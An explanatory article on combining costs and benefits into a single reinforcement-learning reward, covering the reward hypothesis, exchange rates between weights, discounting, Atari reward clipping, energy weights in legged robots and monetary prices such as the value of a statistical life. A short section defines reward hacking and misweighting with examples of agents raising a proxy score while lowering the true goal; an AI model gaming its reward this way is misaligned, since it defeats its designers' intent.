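# Combining costs and benefits into one reward in reinforcement learning: units, weights and their effect on behaviour

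## Why does a learner need all costs and benefits in one number?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever collects more reward over time. Most practical tasks involve several goals. A delivery robot, for example, should be quick, should not drain its battery and should not run into anyone. Because the reward is a single number, its designer has to put speed, energy and safety on one scale and decide how much of one is worth how much of another. Combining several measures of success into one number is called scalarisation.

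In a small teaching example, a mobile robot with a rechargeable battery collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its control program is the agent, or learner. Everything the program cannot change at will, including the robot's own motors and battery, belongs to the environment. At each time step, the agent gets a description of its situation (here, only whether the charge is high or low) and picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to the charger. One step later, it receives a reward and a description of its new situation. The designer gives +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and a person has to fetch the robot. A series of steps with a natural end, such as a working day or a game of chess, is an episode. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is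 low".

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards. Later rewards often count for less, a practice known as discounting:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return at step t, each R is the reward at one later step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The return is a plain sum of the rewards when γ = 1 and only the next reward when γ = 0. With γ = 0.9, a can that the robot picks up ten steps from now adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, times as much to the return as a can picked up on the next step. One reason to discount later rewards is that some tasks never end. A reward of 1 at every step would then add up to infinity without discounting, but to 10 with γ = 0.9. The return also equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on, or Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Because the same action can turn out well or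 badly, training aims for the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that over a day a cautious policy brings in 30 cans and never runs flat, while a bold policy brings in 42 cans and needs five rescues. If one policy had more cans and fewer rescues, it would clearly be better. Here, someone has to decide how to rank the two outcomes, and the learning algorithm cannot go on without that ranking. Some algorithms try an action, compare the reward with the average so far, and make the action more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below. Others estimate the expected return of each action and take the action with the largest. Neither comparison is possible for pairs like (42 cans, 5 rescues) without a rule for putting them in order.

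That ordering can come from a rule with no score, such as "fewer rescues first, and cans only to break ties". If the list of days is finite and the rule ranks every pair without cycles, anyone can number the days from worst to best, and those numbers will give the same ranking as the rule. But because of chance, a policy produces a spread of days, and the order alone doesn't determine whether an even chance of the best day or the worst is better than a guaranteed middling one. To compare policies, the learner needs numbers whose averages show which spread is better.

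### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning assumes that costs and benefits can always be combined into one number. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis, and *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of slides, credits it to a 2004 web page by Richard Sutton and a 2017 online lecture by Michael Littman. In their words, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and "scalar" means that it is a single number rather than a list.

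*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) interprets that sentence phrase by phrase. It treats a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the whole sequence of what the agent observed and did, and, because chance plays a part, as a ranking of lotteries over histories. The environment is not part of the goal and only limits which histories can happen. The "cumulative sum" is the return, with a discount that may differ from one kind of step to another. "Received" means that the learner can work out the number from its own observations or that an outside observer supplies it. "Well thought of" means that for any goal there is some reward and some discount that rank every pair of policies exactly as the goal ranks them. On this reading, the hypothesis is about rankings and does not require anyone with a goal to have a number in mind.

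A claim this strong can hold only for rankings of a certain shape. Four of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues use are the classic ones from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk:

- Completeness: the ranking gives a verdict on every pair of lotteries. A tie counts as a verdict; having no view does not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
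- Independence: if a 30-can day beats a 20-can day, then a coin toss between the 30-can day and a breakdown beats the same toss between the 20-can day and a breakdown. Mixing the same third possibility into both sides never flips the verdict.
- Continuity: if A beats B and B beats C, there are some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain.

Continuity is the condition that introduces exchange rates between outcomes. For a chess program that gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. In a football league that awards 3, 1 and 0 points, a draw is worth the same as a one-in-three chance of a win, so a team that plays for points should take more risks late in a tied match. Assigning a number to each of three possible results is enough to set an exchange rate, even when the numbers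 don't represent money or effort.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions if and only if each history can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the better lottery always has the higher average utility. The ranking fixes these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, much as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is the best reason for thinking that a learner needs one number, because anyone whose ranking meets the conditions already ranks lotteries by the average of a single number, even if they never write it down.

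One number for a whole history still has to be turned into one number per step. A designer could do this by setting the reward for a step to the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far, but Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward may take a complete memory of everything that has happened. A reward that depends only on the latest step (a Markov reward) needs a fifth condition. If the same step is added to the front of two histories, the strength of the preference between the longer histories must equal the strength of the preference between the original ones, multiplied by a discount that belongs to that step. Without discounting, an agent facing a coin toss between a good history and a bad one must therefore not mind which of the two the extra step delays. With all five conditions in place, the utility of a history is the reward for its first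 step plus the discounted utility of the rest, which is the recursive formula for the return.

Researchers disagree about whether the reward hypothesis is true. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the answer depends on what "goals and purposes" means, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas.

### Weighted sums and exchange rates

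Even if a suitable number exists, a designer still has to find it. The commonest method is to measure each thing that matters, multiply each measure by a fixed weight and add up the results:

reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

The m's are the measures at one step (cans collected, rescues needed, joules used) and the w's are the weights, positive for benefits and negative for costs. Defenders of the single reward have sums like this in mind, among others. In 2021, David Silver and colleagues argued for the bolder thesis that maximising reward can account for intelligence as a whole. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", a passage that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes to argue against them.

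For the can robot, the weights are +1 per can and −3 per rescue. Because the return is also a sum, applying the weights at each step gives the same result as applying them to the day's totals, provided that every measure has the same discount. Without discounting, the cautious policy scores 30 and the bold one scores 42 − 3 × 5 = 27. If the weight for a rescue were −2, the bold policy would score higher, with 32 against 30.

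Only the ratios between the weights affect how policies rank. If the designer multiplies both weights by ten, every score grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, which sets how much of one good is worth one unit of another in the reward. In the robot's reward, one rescue is worth three cans. People's choices also reveal exchange rates. A commuter who pays £6 more for a taxi than for the bus, purely to save twenty minutes, is treating an hour as worth at least £18.

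A weighted sum also needs a common unit. For this robot the unit is the can, since the reward counts one can as 1 and values everything else relative to it. The unit could equally be money, minutes or a number with no named unit. The relative values would stay the same as long as the designer converted every weight.

### The common currency in studies of behaviour

The phrase "common currency" has a history in the study of animals, where researchers face a version of the same problem in reverse. They can observe the behaviour but have to infer the scale behind it, if there is one. The philosopher David Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, identifies two widely cited uses of the idea that look alike but concern different things.

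The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wrote in 1986 that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage has to find a "common currency" for comparing the costs and benefits of different courses of action. Their currency is fitness, roughly an animal's contribution to later generations. Fitness is hard to measure, and Spurrett recounts that biologists had most of their success with narrower substitutes, such as the net rate at which a foraging animal takes in energy. These worked well within one activity but were much less help in explaining how an animal divides its time between feeding, mating and avoiding predators, because that requires exchange rates between the different costs and benefits.

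The other use comes from experiments on rats. *Neural basis of utility estimation* (Shizgal, 1997) describes an experiment in which Conover, Woodside and Shizgal fitted rats with a tube into the mouth and an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a region where electrical stimulation acts as a reward. The rats had to choose between a concentrated sugar solution and a burst of stimulation. They chose the sugar when the stimulation was weak and switched when the experimenters raised its frequency. At some frequency in between, the two are worth the same to the rat, so the sugar's value can be expressed as a frequency of stimulation. The two rewards also add together. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, argued from this and from the competition between the rewards that the brain evaluates both in a common currency, carried by the combined firing rate of a population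 of neurons.

Spurrett distinguishes a currency that describes a pattern in an animal's choices ("ultimate") from one that helps produce them ("proximal"). Fitness is an ultimate currency, since a bird can behave as if it were maximising its offspring without anything in its brain representing offspring. The rat experiments are meant to support the stronger claim that the brain itself uses a common scale. That inference is open to challenge, because orderly behaviour doesn't always come from weighing costs and benefits. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they meet, including other sea slugs' eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them, because a hormone released during laying stops the mouth from moving. This looks like a sensible trade-off between food and offspring, but no part of the slug compares the two.

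Spurrett does not discuss reinforcement learning. His nearest example of a currency that produces choices is a chess program that assigns a value to each position it explores and uses those values to pick the best move. A reward function also produces choices, because designers use it to train the learner. The finished policy may run without computing rewards, but it was shaped by them during training. If a designer picks the wrong exchange rate, a robot can therefore learn to behave differently, whereas a biologist who picks the wrong currency for a foraging bird makes the theory worse without changing the bird's behaviour.

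### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe the designer's position with two characters. Alice has a task in mind and translates it into a signal, and Bob, the learning agent, learns from that signal. They show that for some tasks no Markov reward is a faithful translation. Even when a faithful translation exists, Alice may not find it, so it helps to have separate names for what Alice wants and what Bob gets.

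The true reward is the score that would rank outcomes as the designer does. If a parent asks a child to tidy a bedroom, the true reward is the parent's verdict after looking round the room, opening the wardrobe and noticing how late it is. The parent could probably compare any two tidied bedrooms but would struggle to write down a formula for ranking them. In theoretical work, too, researchers usually assume that a true reward exists so that they can measure departures from it.

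The proxy reward is the score the learner actually trains on. The parent can't judge each toy individually, so they offer 10p for every toy that goes into the box. This is quite a reasonable proxy, because on most evenings more toys in the box means a tidier room.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. For example, the child finds that they can tip out the box and fill it again. They earn another 10p a toy, but bedtime slips and a few toys break. Similarly, a program that learns chess from points for captured pieces may find ways to capture pieces while losing the game. Reward hacking doesn't require cunning, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well on the number the designer supplied.

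A proxy can also include the right things but at the wrong exchange rates, which is called misweighting. Suppose the parent values a clean plate ten times as much as a boxed toy but pays 10p for each. A child who can box three toys in the time it takes to wash one plate will earn more from the toys and leave the plates in the sink.

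## How do the exchange rates decide what is learned?

A delivery robot can reach a customer by three routes. The slow route takes 30 minutes and 350 watt-hours (Wh) of battery charge, the steady route 15 minutes and 500 Wh, and the fast route 10 minutes and 900 Wh. Each faster route uses more energy, so the best choice depends on how much energy a minute is worth. If r stands for that exchange rate, in watt-hours per minute, then

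cost = energy + r × minutes

The reward is the cost with a minus sign, so the policy with the highest return is the one that takes the cheapest route.

### Where the robot changes route

The steady route uses 150 Wh more than the slow one and saves 15 minutes, so it is better than the slow route when a minute is worth more than 10 Wh. The fast route uses another 400 Wh to save 5 more minutes, so it is better than the steady route only when a minute is worth more than 80 Wh. The slow and fast routes tie at r = 27.5, but this never affects the choice because the steady route is better than both at that rate. Its total, counting time, is 912.5 Wh, compared with 1,175 Wh for each of the others.

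| r (Wh per minute) | Slow | Steady | Fast | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 620 | 635 | 990 | slow |
| 11 | 680 | 665 | 1,010 | steady |
| 50 | 1,850 | 1,250 | 1,400 | steady |
| 79 | 2,720 | 1,685 | 1,690 | steady |
| 81 | 2,780 | 1,715 | 1,710 | fast |

Raising r from 11 to 79 makes time about seven times as valuable but doesn't change what the robot does, whereas raising it from 9 to 11 halves the delivery time. A designer whose best guess is 30 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and still get the steady route, but a designer whose best guess is 10 can't predict which route the robot will learn.

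These are the routes a perfect learner would pick. At r = 11, the slow route's cost is only 15 Wh (about 2%) higher than the steady route's. A real learner that estimates costs from a limited number of noisy trips could easily settle on either.

### When staying parked wins

So far the robot has had to deliver. Suppose it can also stay on its charger at no cost, and the designer adds a bonus to the reward for each delivery. At r = 50 the lowest-cost trip has a cost of 1,250 Wh, so the robot does better by staying parked whenever the bonus is worth less than that.

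The reward for a delivery doesn't affect which route scores best, only whether any trip scores better than staying parked. The reward needed to make a trip worthwhile rises with r. With a delivery reward of 1,000 Wh, the robot takes the slow route while r is below 10, takes the steady route until r reaches about 33, and stays parked beyond that. Raising r to speed up deliveries would therefore never produce the fast route, and would eventually stop deliveries altogether.

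This happens because a minute on the charger is free. If the reward instead charged for every minute until the parcel arrived, an eight-hour shift on the charger would cost 24,000 Wh at r = 50, and the robot would set off even without a payment. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward of this kind. Their agent controls the acceleration of a simulated particle that starts 90 units from its goal. It loses one point per time step until it arrives and also loses points for fuel, in proportion to how hard it accelerates. The two weights add up to 1. Staying still is the best policy only when the weight on time is exactly zero. (With that weight, the trained agent actually drifted along with a small constant acceleration and never reached the goal.)

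### Why the best policy changes in jumps

The route example follows a general pattern. A fixed policy has fixed expected totals of time and energy, so its score is a straight-line function of r. The slow route scores −350 − 30r, the steady route −500 − 15r and the fast route −900 − 10r. The best achievable score at each r is the height of the highest line. This makes the best score a piecewise linear, convex function of r, which means that its graph consists of straight pieces and bends only upwards. Here the bends are at r = 10 and r = 80. The optimal policy switches abruptly at these points and stays the same between them. With more than two weights, planes replace the lines and boundaries replace the switching points.

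The slope of each piece is minus the delivery time of the best route: −30, then −15, then −10. Because the slope can only rise, a higher price on time never makes the best route slower. To prove this for any two policies, suppose that A is best at one rate, r, and B is best at a higher rate, s. If E is the energy and T the time of each policy, then

E_A + r·T_A ≤ E_B + r·T_B

E_B + s·T_B ≤ E_A + s·T_A

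Adding the two lines and cancelling the energies gives (s − r)·T_B ≤ (s − r)·T_A, so B takes no longer than A. The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size, and it applies only to optimal policies. It also does not show that every policy is optimal at some r, and a later section describes a route that is not optimal at any weight.

The jumps come from having a short list of routes. Friedman and Fontaine's particle can choose any top speed, so its best policy changes gradually. If its acceleration can't exceed 1, the cheapest plan is to accelerate fully to some speed v, coast, and then brake fully. The trip takes v + 90/v units of time and 2v units of fuel. If w₁ is the weight on time and w₂ the weight on fuel, the total cost is lowest when

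v² = 90w₁ / (w₁ + 2w₂)

With all the weight on time, the trip takes about 19 units of time and 19 of fuel. With equal weights, it takes 21.9 of time and 11.0 of fuel, and with a time weight of 0.1, it takes 43.5 of time and 4.4 of fuel. The best score is still a convex function of the weights, but it curves smoothly instead of having corners. Friedman and Fontaine found that their trained agent came close to these optimal plans but did not match them. When fuel mattered most, the agent saved it by accelerating more gently rather than by coasting.

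### Now against later

The discount factor is another exchange rate, between rewards now and rewards later. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot gives minutes no weight, subtracts the energy for the route at departure and adds a reward of 3,000 Wh on arrival. Without discounting, the slow route scores highest because it uses the least energy. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the arrival reward shrinks to 2,219 on the slow route, 2,580 on the steady route and 2,713 on the fast route. After subtracting the energy, the steady route scores highest with 2,080, against 1,869 for the slow route and 1,813 for the fast one.

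With discounting of 1% per minute, the first minute of delay reduces the value of the payment by 1%, or 30 Wh, which is in the range of r that favours the steady route. If the designer raises the payment to 12,000 Wh, the reduction is 120 Wh and the fast route becomes the better choice. So with discounting, the payment affects the choice of route as well as the decision to set off.

Designers often pick the discount factor to make learning easier, and *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this can change what the agent is aiming for. In Atari games that give the player several lives, some designers end the training episode as soon as the agent loses one, although the game goes on. This gives every point scored after that a weight of zero.

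### The weight on paper and its influence

A weight has no meaning without the units of the quantity it multiplies. Suppose the robot's designer makes the weights on time and energy add up to 1, as Friedman and Fontaine did. If energy is in watt-hours, the route switches at time weights of about 0.91 and 0.99. A designer who tried time weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 would get the slow route every time and might conclude that the weight has no effect. If energy is in kilowatt-hours, the route switches at about 0.01 and 0.07, and the same nine trials would all give the fast route. Equal weights would therefore give the slowest delivery with watt-hours and the fastest with kilowatt-hours.

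Even in sensible units, a term influences the choice between policies only if it differs between them. If loading the parcel takes 200 Wh whichever route the robot takes, every trip uses 200 Wh more and the switching points between routes don't move. Multiplying the loading energy by ten wouldn't move them either, although the robot would need a larger payment to leave its charger.

How often a reward arrives also matters. Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, trained a two-wheeled robot that uses propellers to help it climb steps. Reaching the goal pays 1,000 points once and ends the episode. But a robot that makes no progress can still collect about 9 points at every step for its posture and its use of the propellers, and there are 50 steps in a second. Leaving discounting aside, lingering near the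 goal for 112 steps, or just over two seconds, pays better than finishing. The researchers corrected for this by adding 9 points to the goal reward for each step left in the 12-second episode. (Per-step penalties can have the reverse effect and make it pay to end an episode early, as a later section explains.)

A penalty with a small enough weight may have almost no effect on what is learned. *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, says that designers tend to add energy penalties so that they don't disturb the main task, and that these penalties then do little to reduce excessive torque. It also says that such weights are hard to tune because they have no clear physical meaning.

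Multiplying all the rewards by the same factor doesn't change how policies rank, but it can affect how well an algorithm learns. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested this on a small game called Catch with A2C, a standard learning algorithm, using 12 training runs for each setting. A2C scored 0.993 with the ordinary rewards but only 0.002 with rewards 1,000 times as large. Adding PopArt, a method that rescales the numbers the algorithm learns to predict, brought the score back to 0.996. With rewards 1,000 times smaller than the ordinary ones, A2C scored close to zero with or without PopArt. In many algorithms, larger returns lead to larger updates during training, so a common factor can make the updates too large or too small for the algorithm to learn well.

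### Clipped scores in Atari games

This sensitivity was a problem for researchers who wanted one learning program to play many Atari games. The highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced a learning algorithm called DQN, counted every gain in score as +1, every loss as −1 and no change as 0 during training. This practice, known as reward clipping, made it easier to use the same learning settings for all the games, though the paper warned that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Later versions cut off rewards at −1 and 1, which has the same effect on whole-number scores.

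Clipping changes the exchange rates within a game. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) notes that in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100. A ghost is therefore worth at least four pellets under the game's own scoring, but only one after clipping. If every gain is larger than one point, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to score as often as possible, however small the gains. In one shooting game, the agent trained on clipped rewards fired at anything that moved and ignored the mothership.

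Whether clipping does any harm depends on the game. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) says that it makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. But the paper adds that overall results tend to be good, because collecting many rewards of any size suits the design of many Atari games. Performance on some games even got worse when the 2016 researchers removed the clipping.

Training on the true scores instead of clipped ones also caused problems. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 games and measured its score in each as a percentage of human performance. Without PopArt, the median score was about 60% with clipping and close to 0% with the true scores. With PopArt, it was 110% with clipping and 101% with the true scores. So most of the benefit of clipping in this experiment came from keeping the numbers manageable, and PopArt could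 do that without making a ghost worth the same as a pellet. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a different method became more common in later Atari agents, which is to compress large rewards instead of cutting them off, so that they still count for more than small ones. A later section covers the role of normalisation in language-model training.

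### Energy weights and the gaits of robots

A weight's effect is easier to see in legged robots, because a change of gait is obvious. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to move at a target speed while using little energy. They fixed the energy weight at 0.04 and varied the target speed. The robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, although no term in the reward specified a gait. Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet at high frequency at every speed, and this tapping could burn out a real robot's motors.

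In this reward, the robot loses 20 points for each metre per second by which it misses the target speed, and 0.04 points for each watt of mechanical power. The exchange rate is therefore 500 watts for each metre per second. The robot also gets a survival bonus of 20 times the target speed, which cancels the penalty for standing still. Moving at the target speed therefore earns more than standing still if it takes less than 500 joules per metre. During training, the robot first learned to stand still and later learned to move.

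Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, found that a fixed weight on power usually works only within a narrow range of speeds, because the size of the energy term changes with speed. They divided energy by the distance covered and converted the result into a reward between 0 and 1. Then they trained policies with different weights on it:

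- At 0, the robot bounced at all speeds, with all four feet leaving the ground almost together.
- At 0.5, it still used much more energy than at 1.
- At 1, it walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones.
- At 1.5, it stopped moving whenever the command was above 1.9 metres per second.

The reward for matching the commanded forward speed is at most 1. With a weight of 1.5, the energy term can be larger than that, which may explain why the robot did not follow fast commands.

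Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, found a smoother trade-off on rough ground. They varied the energy weight from 0 to 0.008 in simulation and report 12 training runs at each end. With no energy term, the robot used a bounding gait and had a cost of transport (energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance) of 1.18. At 0.008 it trotted, and its cost of transport fell to 0.28, but the difficulty of the terrain it could handle also fell, from level 3.72 to level 3.11 of the training course. Both measures declined as the energy weight increased, and the robot learned to walk at every setting.

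The same energy weight can have very different effects on two robots. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a reward like Liang's on a larger robot, the AlienGo. With an energy weight of 0.5, it sank into a crouch and didn't produce enough torque to hold itself up, while the smaller Go1 had been stable with weights up to 1. This was a single demonstration, and Liang and colleagues had used their weight of 1 on another robot, the ANYmal-C, without trouble in simulation. When Kordos and colleagues moved to two other rob、models, they scaled the energy weight in proportion to the robot's mass, and both learned an efficient trot.

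Li and colleagues measured how much reliability falls as the energy weight rises. Starting from a robot that had already learned to climb without an energy penalty, they trained five versions, with energy weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and tested them on steps 6 cm high. They compared energy use only between episodes in which the robot climbed exactly one step, since a robot that gives up would otherwise look efficient.

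| Energy weight | Mean energy when climbing one step | Episodes with at least one step climbed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 J | 52.6% |
| 4 | 658 J | 39.8% |
| 8 | 505 J | 11.8% |

A weight of 4 cut energy use by 11% and successful climbs by about a quarter. Raising the weight from 4 to 6 made no clear difference to the success rate, but at 8 the rate collapsed. Although a weight of 4 is higher than the weights of 1 to 2 on many of the other terms, the penalty is only about 1 point per step at the 286 watts this version draws on average. The robot can collect about 9 points per step without making progress. Some of those points are for using the propellers, so the reward encourages part of the same effort that it penalises.

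The flat stretch followed by a collapse looks like the behaviour of the delivery robot, which doesn't respond to most changes in r and then abruptly stays parked. However, Li and colleagues trained only one robot per weight, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether, at a weight of 8, avoiding the steps had become the best policy or climbing was still better and the training failed to preserve it.

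## Should the score be in money, time or energy, and where do the prices come from?

The designer of the delivery robot counted costs in watt-hours, and so had to decide how many watt-hours a minute was worth. Minutes or dollars would have worked too. With any of these units, the designer can measure some costs directly and has to find conversion rates for the rest.

Money is a good unit for tasks whose results already appear in someone's accounts. In trading, the reward can be the profit or loss on each sale, and in tax collection it can be the amount recovered minus the cost of recovering it. The designer can also use existing prices for fuel, repairs and wages, but has to find prices for delays, injuries and discomfort, which have none.

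Time is a suitable unit when the aim is to finish quickly, such as getting out of a maze. The agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until it exits. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps, so the quickest policy is the best. If the maze has a toll gate, the designer also has to decide how many steps the toll is worth.

Energy is a suitable unit for locomotion because a simulator can calculate each motor's mechanical power from its torque and speed. Everything else in the reward has to be converted to joules or watts. For example, Fu and colleagues' reward for a four-legged robot expressed speed errors in watts. Deciding how many joules a fall should count for is much harder.

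### Changing the unit

As with the can robot, the unit doesn't affect which policy is best once the designer has fixed all the rates. At 50 Wh per minute, the slow, steady and fast routes total 1,850, 1,250 and 1,400 Wh. Dividing by 50 gives 37, 25 and 28 minutes. If electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same totals are 55.5, 37.5 and 42 cents, so the steady route has the lowest total in every unit.

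The unit does affect how easily a designer can find the rates and check them. Few people know how many watt-hours a minute is worth. In money, 50 Wh per minute is 90 cents an hour, and many customers would pay more than that to avoid an hour's wait. The fast route becomes the best choice at 80 Wh per minute, which is only $1.44 an hour. So the 50 Wh rate, which looked moderate in watt-hours, is probably too low, unless customers hardly notice the wait or battery wear makes a watt-hour cost much more than its electricity.

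### A financial score for driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest money as the unit of reward for self-driving cars. A drive can affect many things, including progress towards the destination, time, collisions, compliance with the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the world outside the car. They propose scoring a drive by the change it causes in expected net profit, added up over all stakeholders, who can include passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, nearby pedestrians and residents, and society at large.

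If every term is in dollars, the designer can add them without choosing weights. But the prices then determine how much each outcome counts, so the designer still has to get them right. For outcomes with no market price, Knox and colleagues suggest using people's willingness to pay, the most someone would give up to obtain or avoid an outcome.

Researchers can ask people what they would pay (stated preference) or infer it from what they do (revealed preference). The commuter's taxi fare in the first section is an example of revealed preference. The US Department of Transportation (2024) uses revealed preferences to put a dollar value on wider pavements, slower traffic and gentler slopes for pedestrians.

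Knox and colleagues only proposed the financial score. They didn't train a car on it, and they knew of nobody who had used money as the objective for autonomous driving. But they were surprised at how easily they could price some outcomes, and their main example is the risk of death.

### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that, on average, prevent one death among them. HHS (2021), the US health department, gives an example. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to reduce their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, then

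total payment = 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million

expected deaths prevented = 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1

The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer. This figure is a price for small changes in risk, and it becomes less reliable as the risk grows. It does not mean that anyone would accept certain death for $10 million, or could pay that much to escape it.

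Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2020, which was $11.6 million. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives the current figure as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that price, a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $14.20.

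The department adjusts the figure for changes in prices and real incomes. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Gribbin, 2008) gives the department's initial value, in 1993, as $2.5 million. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen since. A designer who copies a price from an old paper could therefore undervalue safety, particularly if the other prices in the reward are up to date.

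### The price of an hour

The US Department of Transportation also publishes values for travel time. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* bases them on a percentage of hourly income that depends on the purpose, mode and distance of the trip. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the federal values in 2024 dollars as $21.80 an hour for local personal trips, $28.20 for personal trips between cities and $37.20 for trucks and business travel.

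Time spent walking, waiting, changing vehicles or standing in a crowded one counts double. If a driverless taxi used these prices, arriving three minutes late would cancel out the benefit of a ride six minutes shorter.

The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for grant applicants, includes a worked example with both kinds of price. A railway crossing delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes on average, with 1.52 people in each car, and seven people have died there in ten years. A $50 million project would separate the road from the railway. Assuming that this ends both the delays and the deaths, the yearly benefits are:

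time: 1,000 × 2/60 × 1.52 × 365 × $21.80 = $403,155

safety: 7/10 × $13.7 million = $9,590,000

The value of a life is $13.7 million here because the example uses 2024 dollars. The safety benefit is about 24 times the time benefit, and the two can now be added and compared with the project's cost.

These prices also set an exchange rate between time and risk. One statistical life is worth about 628,000 hours of local travel, or 72 years of travelling day and night. Saving one passenger two minutes is worth 73 cents, so if death and delay were the only considerations, a car should accept an extra risk of death of at most about 1 in 19 million to save that time. Most people would find that limit easier to dispute than a weight of 0.4 on safety.

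Even with the right prices, a learner may struggle. If it acts ten times a second, each step costs about 0.06 cents of one passenger's time, while a death costs $13.7 million, more than 20 billion times as much. In the Catch experiment described earlier, A2C failed when the rewards were only 1,000 times their usual size.

### Official prices disagree

California's value for an hour of personal travel is $16.45, in 2021 dollars. Adjusting it for inflation at the rate Caltrans applies to wages gives about $18.90, still almost $3 below the federal value. For a ton of carbon dioxide, Caltrans lists $48 in its own model and lists no federal value.

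The US Department of Transportation recommended a price for carbon dioxide in its 2024 guidance. It removed the price in May 2025, citing an executive order and a memorandum from the White House budget office. In the same update, it raised the recommended discount rate for most benefits from 3.1% to 7% a year, following a reinstated budget-office circular from 1992. The change reduces the present value of a dollar of benefit twenty years away from 54 cents to 26 cents.

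Neither change came from a new measurement of what people would pay, so a designer who uses official prices also adopts the policy decisions behind them. A reward based on the current federal list would give a delivery fleet no reason to cut carbon emissions except to save fuel.

### Fines, unfinished trips and harms counted twice

Prices don't help if the designer is measuring the wrong things. Knox and colleagues tried to define three terms of a reward for driving (progress, obeying the law and passenger experience) and had trouble with all three.

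One option considered was to measure compliance with the law by the penalties for breaking it. But these include fines, time lost to police and courts, and perhaps time in prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. An hour in prison is surely worse than an hour in traffic, so the official value of travel time can't be used for both. The penalties also leave out costs to other people, such as the cost of enforcing the law.

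Fines create a further problem for a score that covers all stakeholders. If the government is one of them, it gains what the driver loses, so the fine cancels out. The score would then have to count the harm that the law is meant to prevent, such as the danger of speeding past a school. Economists call payments like fines transfers, and the US Department of Transportation leaves tolls and taxes out of vehicle operating costs partly because they are transfers too.

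For progress, the obvious measure is the fraction of the route that the car completes. Suppose one taxi service always stops exactly halfway, while another cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. The average progress is the same:

always stops halfway: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

cancels half its trips: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Knox and colleagues write that they would certainly prefer the service that cancels. A higher price per kilometre would not distinguish between the two services, because it would raise both scores equally. The measure is wrong because it counts every kilometre as equally useful, when most of the value comes from arriving.

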